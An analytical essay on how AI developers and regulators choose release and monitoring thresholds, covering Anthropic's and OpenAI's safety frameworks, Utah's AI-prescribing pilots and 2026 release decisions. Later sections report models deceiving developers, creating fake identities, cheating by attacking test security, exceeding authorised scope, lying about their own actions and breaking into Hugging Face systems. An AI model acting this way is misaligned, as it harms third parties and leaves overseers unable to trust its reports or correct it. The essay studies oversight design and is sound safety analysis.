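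With these settings, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 336 days and detects the change after about 8 days on average. A developer who instead looked at each day separately and reacted to any index above 2.75 would get the same rate of false alarms but take about 25 days to notice the change.

Minimax is much easier to defend here than in the release decision. The developer limits false alarms before considering the worst case, so it can't end up sounding the alarm every day. Its actions also depend on the data, whereas no imperfect test could change the minimax developer's decision about release. The limit on false alarms explains the difference because it restrains caution, as the losses from caution do in a Bayesian calculation.

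However, the limit has to cover all the alarms together, because a developer who runs this CUSUM rule on 100 separate indices will get about two false alarms a week.

### What false alarms do to reviewers

When a person checks each alarm, the number of false alarms affects how well that person works. Hospitals have the most experience with this problem, which staff call alarm fatigue. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors on 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89 per cent of them false. In a 2015 study at a children's hospital, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses responded more slowly to patients whose monitors had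 recently given more alarms that needed no action.

People also miss rare things simply because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

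In the worked example, reviewers using the Bayesian threshold would read 3,000 sessions in every million, of which about 3 per cent are harmful. If they decided which sessions to stop and overlooked 30 per cent of the harmful ones, they would stop about 63 per cent of all harmful sessions. With the minimax threshold, they would read 242,000 sessions in every million, of which only about one in 2,400 is harmful. If they then overlooked 40 per cent of the harmful ones, they would stop about 60 per cent of all harmful sessions, which is fewer than with the Bayesian threshold even though the monitor is more sensitive.

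A team that can read only 3,000 sessions would start with the highest scores and stop at a score of about 2.75, so the low threshold would lengthen the queue without changing which sessions the team reads.

This evidence comes from wards and laboratories, and people who review AI alarms may behave differently. A developer can test its own reviewers by slipping known harmful examples into their queue, as airports do with images of weapons, and counting how many they catch. The developer can then account for their miss rate when setting the threshold.

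### Loosening oversight as evidence grows

A developer knows little about a new system's error rate, so checking every decision is worth the effort at first. As results accumulate, another check is less likely to find anything, and the same effort could go elsewhere. A state-approved pilot in Utah follows this pattern. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions that an AI system issues without an office visit.

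In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*; ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

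The number of patients is small. If doctors found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate would be about 3 per cent. After 500 clean cases it would be about 0.6 per cent. That would be poor evidence for a system that prescribed blood thinners, but it is more reasonable here because the pilot covers only creams and other skin treatments, excludes severe acne, and lets the system choose only from treatments approved in advance. Most mistakes should be minor, and the patient can stop using the product.

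Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. Up to four patients in 100 might therefore get a treatment a doctor would not have chosen, though doctors also disagree with one another about how to treat acne.

A doctor who approves each prescription can stop a bad one, while a doctor who reviews them daily can only limit how long the patient uses it and how many others get the same one. A weekly sample mainly helps the doctor detect changes in the error rate. If the doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate jumps to 5 per cent, the chance of seeing at least one error in the first week is 64 per cent. If the rate rises to only 1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent, and the first error will take more than five weeks to appear on average. The doctor could tell a real deterioration from one unlucky case by adding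 up results from week to week, as in CUSUM.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a longer review schedule. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If there were no serious errors, the upper limit would fall to about 1.2 per cent after the first 250 patients and about 0.24 per cent after all 1,250.

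The state's medical board still urged Utah to suspend that pilot immediately. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This is a good answer for the first stage, since a careful doctor can catch a bad renewal before it reaches the patient. It would not work later, when the case for continuing has to rest on the results. The results from the first five months came from a small sample that the company's own doctors had assessed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state's AI office has begun an independent review.

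The number of patients is a weak reason to loosen oversight unless their results were good. A developer who copies this kind of schedule should write down in advance how many errors would delay the next stage and how many would send the system back to the previous one. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health has two terms that others could copy too. All the parties must sign any change to the safety plan, so the company can't relax it alone. The company also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm, which gives it a stronger financial reason to monitor the system closely.

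*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are in general becoming harder to monitor. A developer that replaces the model behind a product should therefore return to the stricter stage of review until it has measured the monitor's error rates again.

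## Finding the criterion inside a frontier safety framework

Frontier safety frameworks, the rules that developers publish for their most capable models, rarely name a decision criterion, and their key terms are often vague. A reader can still roughly infer the criterion by asking five questions about the text.

1. Is there a fixed bar for risk? A developer that promises to get below a set level, and may stop there, is satisficing. One that promises the smallest possible worst case is following minimax.
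2. Do benefits count? Under expected loss they must. If no benefit can excuse a risk above the bar, the bar is a constraint.
3. What does the developer presume when evidence is missing? If it treats a danger as real until tests exclude it, it is reasoning from the worst case. A Bayesian would use a best estimate.
4. Are rivals' systems part of the comparison? Expected loss and minimax regret both rank options by the differences between them, so harm that a rival would cause anyway drops out. It doesn't drop out of a fixed bar on total risk.
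5. Who must prove what? The answer determines what happens when nobody can prove anything, which is common.

The answers only suggest a criterion. Every match below between a text and a criterion is an interpretation.

A framework's date also matters, because companies revise these documents. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorted capabilities by the levels in the 2025 text. Both companies also publish separate documents to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) calls its older framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so that is the document to read for OpenAI's criterion.

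### How Anthropic's test changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it would strengthen its safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3, which covered misuse and theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not adequately protect against misuse, even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model.

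This reads most like satisficing. Anthropic had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development when it designed the safeguards, but once the standard was set, a model's usefulness did not excuse missing it. Anthropic added in a footnote that among interim safeguards that met the standard, it would choose those that changed customers' experience least, whereas a developer following minimax would have chosen the safest.

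Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, Anthropic instead aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its models that includes a risk-benefit determination, explaining whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

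Expected loss is the closest criterion, because benefits and harms now count in the same judgement. But Anthropic doesn't commit to stating probabilities or to measuring benefits and harms on one scale, so two careful people could reach opposite determinations from the same evidence.

Asking whether benefits exceed costs is also a weaker test than minimising expected loss. Suppose that, in the running table, the probability of danger is 3 per cent and that of the flawed state is still 8 per cent. Full release has an expected loss of 7.6, compared with 10 for holding, so its benefits exceed its costs. But a staged release has an expected loss of only 3.7. A reader of a Risk Report should therefore check whether Anthropic compared the release with more cautious releases or only with not releasing.

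Version 3.4 keeps the fixed bar as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model passes a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. For the weapons threshold, the argument should cover individuals and small teams who use or steal the model. For models that could automate AI research, it should also cover malicious insiders, and Anthropic suggests controls that would apply even to a company's chief executive. Anthropic promises less when acting alone. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons, and it has published goals for the rest.

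Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
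- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" is a demanding condition. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

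Both promises to delay depend on evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether they apply. Missing evidence about rivals leaves Anthropic with no duty to delay, whereas under version 2.2 missing evidence about a model led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. That may well be sincere, but outsiders can't hold a company to a promise to consider something.

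### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to Anthropic's older text. OpenAI says it will not deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The word "sufficiently" means the risk only has to be low enough, whereas "minimize" alone would suggest minimax.

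OpenAI uses two capability thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. A model with Critical capability opens a new kind of route, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

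An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the final decision. The group's list of considerations includes the model's capability, the associated risks, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the risk that other developers' models already pose, but not the benefits of the particular model. The group tries to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing severe risks. As in Anthropic's footnote, convenience matters only when choosing among options that are safe enough.

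OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, rightly objects that the text is not much of a commitment because it specifies no level of assurance. One reviewer could accept a 1 per cent chance of severe harm and another only one in a million, and both could claim to be following the framework. For Critical models, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This does not set a fixed bar, because OpenAI had not yet written the standard and would decide for itself what the standard required.

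Google DeepMind (2025) says its Frontier Safety Framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity, explicitly determines whether a risk is acceptable, and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level. In April 2026 the company added another set of levels, called tracked capability levels, in some domains. Judging whether a risk is acceptable again suggests satisficing, and the early safeguards provide a margin in case a test misses something.

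The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach, and developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They define the acceptance criteria themselves, usually as tiers of capability, but must include a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments. A regulator can ask them to justify the criteria they choose.

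### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. This meant identifying the most likely and serious ways the model could cause harm, and running tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, and forecast how much later improvements might raise the test results. If it could not show all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

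This rule treats missing evidence as bad news. Let C be the set of capability levels that the evidence has not excluded, and let R(g, c) be the risk that remains with safeguards g if the true level is c. The developer needs safeguards for which

max over c in C of R(g, c) ≤ the acceptable level.

Taking the maximum is worst-case reasoning, but the developer can stop once the risk is acceptable, which is satisficing. This combination avoids Savage's main objection to minimax as long as tests can rule out a dangerous level, because a good result then removes that level from C and the developer can use lighter safeguards.

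OpenAI's framework leaves more to judgement, but the company applied a similar presumption in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all its work as an agent, including during training, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. About three and a half weeks later, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further tests had led it to conclude that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The early precautions were justified here, but one case can't show how often such a trigger would be a false alarm.

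Whether the trigger is sensible depends on what it requires. Suppose a model could cause a loss of 200, and extra safeguards would prevent all of it. If the safeguards cause a loss of only 2, through false alarms and staff time, they are worth having whenever the probability of danger is above 1 per cent. A developer that can't exclude the danger will often think it at least that likely, so the trigger and expected loss lead to the same decision. If the only adequate safeguard is a long pause that causes a loss of 100, the pause is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 50 per cent. But the trigger requires the pause until someone can rule out the danger, however unlikely it is.

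Anthropic met this problem as its models improved, and in announcing version 3.0 it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. A developer in this position resembles Savage's ladder owner, who replaces the ladder however well it does in the tests, because no test the developer can run in time will remove the dangerous level from C.

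A trigger with burdensome consequences also puts pressure on the people who assess whether a model has met it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its policy updates that it had determined its newest model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It conceded in the same note that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, and it replaced the policy two weeks later.

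### Marginal risk

Anthropic changed its policy mainly because of other developers. Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's system adds to the risk from other available systems. We can see how much it matters with just two options, holding and full release, and two states, sound and dangerous. Suppose a rival's system is already public. If the developer's system is dangerous, so is the rival's, which will do 180 of the 200 points of harm whatever the developer does. The new figures are invented.

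| | Sound | Dangerous, no rival | Dangerous, rival already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | 10 | 190 |
| Full release | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Extra loss from release | −10 | 190 | 10 |

Without the rival, full release has the lower expected loss only if the probability of danger is below 5 per cent, and the rival's presence raises that threshold to 50 per cent. The dangerous outcome is as bad as before, but the developer's choice now makes little difference to it. Someone minimising expected loss should accept this reasoning if the figures are right, but it isn't open to someone who had promised to keep total risk below a fixed level, because the rival's harm counts towards the total.

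Developers have used this reasoning more freely over time. Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards imminent global catastrophe, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, published by the research organisation GovAI. By version 2.2, a footnote said Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then be adding little risk of its own. In version 3.4, the same idea appears in the introduction as a reason for the policy's whole structure.

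OpenAI has a similar clause with stricter conditions. If it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk from other developers' models in every case, so rivals affect its decisions even without this clause.

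Under marginal reasoning, small increases in risk can add up when each developer takes the latest release as its starting point. If five successive releases each add a tenth to the existing risk, the total rises by 61 per cent. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this process, but standards can still fall towards those of the least careful company.

A fixed starting date is a better remedy. When OpenAI assesses whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. In version 2.2, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 to measure the risk that the current generations of models had created together. A developer that measures its models this way can't hide the total risk, though it can still argue that its own contribution is small.

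The other weakness is that a rival's behaviour may depend on the developer's. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If a release leads a rival to hurry its next model, some of the rival's risk was avoidable, and the developer should count it as its own. The third column of the table above would not apply if holding would have persuaded the rival to withdraw its system.

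Anthropic also attaches conditions. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, must approve the Risk Report. These conditions make the argument more visible, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic may accept.

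### The dispute over Anthropic's revision

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gives the fullest defence of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing in a personal capacity. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that the company would then have to protect its models against state-backed attacks. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or deploying models only in very limited settings.

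Karnofsky doubts that such a pause would have made the world safer, because some companies not far behind would have treated it as an opportunity. It also would not have been a convincing warning, because Anthropic would have been pausing over a danger it could not rule out rather than one it had good evidence for. Karnofsky also describes enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, because any other conclusion would have been very damaging. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

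Karnofsky instead proposes setting goals that are ambitious but achievable, and compares this to a runner who does better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. He thinks policies should seek the most risk reduction for a given amount of "business pain", which is closer to weighing outcomes than to satisficing. One of his reasons is that requirements that look unreasonable lead staff to meet the letter of a rule rather than its purpose.

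Karnofsky's own account contains the best evidence against his view. He believes that without something very much like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks as it did. That policy made the defences a condition of launching the most capable models. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from a public goal that leaders supported, and that the fear of embarrassment can replace the threat of a pause. He may be right, but the old policy combined the goal with the threat, so we can't tell from its success how well the goal would work alone.

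Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but became more positive as they studied the details. They accept that the competitive problem is real, and that an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They welcome the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and note that the company has kept its existing safeguards. But they think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. This worries them less than it otherwise would, because the old policy had an escape clause and they already doubted that the company would pause.

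Williams and Freund's most useful observation is that the new policy changes Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might often lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic had perfect information about its rivals. When it lacks that information, the new policy lets it keep the weaker safeguards, whereas under the old one it would have kept the stronger ones. Williams and Freund also object that the company still largely evaluates its own work. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that would prevent readers from judging its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it.

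Other critics are more concerned with trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and examines how far the company broke its promises. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A promise to pause can reassure rivals and governments only if they expect the company to keep it when doing so becomes difficult.

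In November 2026 the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a much harsher statement, whose signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree on what Anthropic should do instead.

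The accusation of racing is partly separate from the dispute about the policy's wording. Someone could agree with Karnofsky that a promise to pause unilaterally was unworkable and still think that Anthropic should move more slowly than it does. Karnofsky makes a good case against a trigger that could require a pause of several years on ambiguous evidence, but the case for leaving the replacement so open is weaker. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a set capability. Neither measure would have required Anthropic to fall behind its rivals.

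### Who must prove what

US proposals in 2026 differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which is not law, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A bill that Anthropic circulated privately, which is also not law, would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

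If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can't release the model under the first approach, and the government can't stop it under the second. Suppose the evidence shows only that the probability of danger in the running table is between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Staged release is better than full release when that probability is above about 0.9 per cent. The table compares three possible legal standards, with invented numbers because the bills don't state any.

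| Standard of proof | Result on this evidence |
|---|---|
| Developer must show that danger is below 0.9% | No full release |
| Government must show that danger is above 0.9% | Full release |
| Government must show that danger is above 50% | Full release |

The first two rows have the same threshold and differ only in the burden of proof. Under expected loss, the burden should fall on the side whose mistake would be worse. Over this range, wrongly allowing full release can raise the expected loss by 7.6, while wrongly limiting the developer to a staged release can raise it by only about 1.5, so the developer should bear the burden of proof. For a product that could do only minor harm, wrongly limiting release could easily be the worse mistake.

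The third row is one way a court might read "imminent catastrophic risk", if it required the government to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not. Full release would then go ahead even if everyone agreed that the probability of danger was 40 per cent. At that probability, the expected loss from full release would be about 82, compared with 9 for a staged release. A court might accept a lower probability when the harm is so large, but "imminent" would still be a problem, because the first serious misuse may come a year after a developer publishes a model's weights, when no court order can recall them.

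If systems need prior approval, officials who fear blame for a disaster may refuse useful ones, as critics say drug regulators do with useful drugs. Under a "cannot rule it out" standard, they could refuse almost anything. A law could reduce this problem by stating what evidence is enough, setting a deadline for the decision, and letting officials approve a staged release when the evidence doesn't support a full one.

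The other two major proposals that Transformer describes would also let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how the new regulator used its powers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators could see much of the evidence that only developers have now, which would make it fairer to put the burden of proof on the government. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful even when nobody can prove a danger in advance, but it works poorly for a catastrophe so large that the company could not pay for the damage.

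## Checking real release decisions against the criteria

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made several release decisions without knowing how dangerous the model was. Most of these decisions fit more than one criterion, so the most informative details are those for which the criteria give different answers, such as whether a developer released a model knowing that its safeguards could fail.

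### Two precautionary releases in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards and continued testing it. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model met its threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not concluded that the model did. It could instead have released the model with its older safeguards, or held it until more tests settled the question. The stronger safeguards required extra computation and tighter security around the model's weights, and they led to some refusals of harmless questions.

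OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as having High capability in biology and released it with classifiers running on all traffic. In June 2025, as its models approached that threshold, OpenAI had already outlined the safeguards and outside testing it would use.

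Each company assumed the worst about what its model could do and then accepted safeguards that were good enough. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, required this approach.

A developer who weighed outcomes by probability could easily have made the same two choices, because the safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm from an attack. Minimax explains the choices less well, because Anthropic knew from its own tests that some jailbreaks got past its classifiers, so releasing Opus 4 could still, in the worst case, help someone build a weapon.

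### Holding back the Mythos models

Anthropic took a more costly precaution in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes "a striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. The model was also much better at attacking software. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, recounts that Anthropic responded by publishing its evidence, giving selected organisations access through Project Glasswing (a joint effort to secure critical software), and keeping its Mythos-class models from general release until June.

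By then Anthropic had stronger safeguards ready. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, but its classifiers block more requests. Mythos 5 stayed invitation-only. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Ordinary users waited about two months for the model, but the delay was less wasteful because defenders were using it in the meantime. Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Withholding the model from everyone would have left those flaws for others to find.

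Expected loss explains this decision best. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for offensive cyber capability, so it didn't require the delay. The company first gave access to the people most likely to do good with the model, then widened access once doing so was less risky. A developer following minimax would have had trouble justifying even the limited release.

Limited access did not prevent every leak. In April, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, and Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem only from an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes. The 18 in the running table is based on the assumption that a developer can quickly withdraw a staged release. A developer who makes this assumption should allow for the time it takes to notice a problem as well as the time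 it takes to respond.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's decision about Astra began with an accident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but on 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Its framework then required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

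OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the expense and delays caused by its precautions. After the Hugging Face incident, the company began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August. Monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure.

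OpenAI decided on 1 September that its safeguards were sufficient, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users got it within days (The Next Web, *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks*, 2026). It restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

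Two test results supported the decision. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model's own refusals fell by about four fifths, before any other safeguard acted. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, the older model tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

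OpenAI assumed the worst until it had evidence about Astra's abilities, built safeguards to match, and released the model when it judged the remaining risk low enough, which is another example of satisficing. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted.

The evidence of better behaviour soon looked weaker. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it described as real. OpenAI's tests and the institute's tests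 gave the model different opportunities to misbehave, and good behaviour in one set was a poor guide to behaviour in the other.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. People expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

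*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) summarises two regressions that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described. The new model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive, including about its own actions, and to exceed its authorised scope in pursuit of a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a website and lets it edit the site's code. If the agent finds a colleague's password and uses it to change the server settings, it has exceeded its scope, even if the site is now faster. If it then reports that it edited only the code, the user won't know there are server changes to undo.

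Greater persistence may have made the model both more useful and more dangerous. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Jain judged that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI kept the model back to improve it, rather than releasing it widely or giving it to a few vetted organisations under close monitoring. It announced this a day before DevDay, its conference for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and they only had to wait until the next version for an improvement on it.

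This makes holding much easier to justify than it was in the running table. If we leave out the flawed state for simplicity and assume that the upgrade offers a tenth of the benefit of a new product, holding loses 1 instead of 10, and a staged release of a sound system loses 0.3 instead of 3. The table below gives the probabilities of danger at which each option has the lowest expected loss.

| Case (invented losses) | Full release is best | Staged release is best | Holding is best |
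|---|---|---|---|
| New product | below 1.6% | 1.6% to 47% | above 47% |
| Upgrade | below 0.16% | 0.16% to 4% | above 4% |
| Upgrade, with trouble that takes 30 days to notice and stop | below 0.22% | 0.22% to 1.1% | above 1.1% |

The last row uses the earlier assumption that a dangerous system under staged release loses 4, plus 2 for each of the 30 days until withdrawal, or 64 in all. A model that misreports its own actions is likely to take longer to catch. Both regressions therefore strengthen the case for holding, because a model's tendency to exceed its scope makes danger more likely and its dishonesty makes a staged release less safe. A developer weighing outcomes by probability could hold such an upgrade when the probability of danger is about 1 per cent, without giving the worst case special weight.

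"Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests satisficing, while balancing persistence against unauthorised behaviour sounds more like minimising expected loss. Both descriptions fit if OpenAI weighed the two when it set the bar and then applied the bar to this model. In August it had raised its requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour, which is some sign that it did not invent the standard after seeing these results. Minimax explains the decision poorly, because OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra even though the UK institute had just published worrying findings about it.

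Outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) mostly welcomed the decision but disliked the way it was made. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that companies will stop a release when safety tests fall short, but wanted independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable rules led by governments, and thought that slowing development was beside the point. Jackson similarly argued that even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, a rival may have an incentive to use the delay to get ahead.

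Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. The comparison supports a fixed safety threshold that no benefit can override. It is persuasive if the failures are frequent and severe, but every car's brakes fail occasionally, and regulators have to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Baronchelli also acknowledged that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI avoided a serious danger or held back a useful product over a small one.

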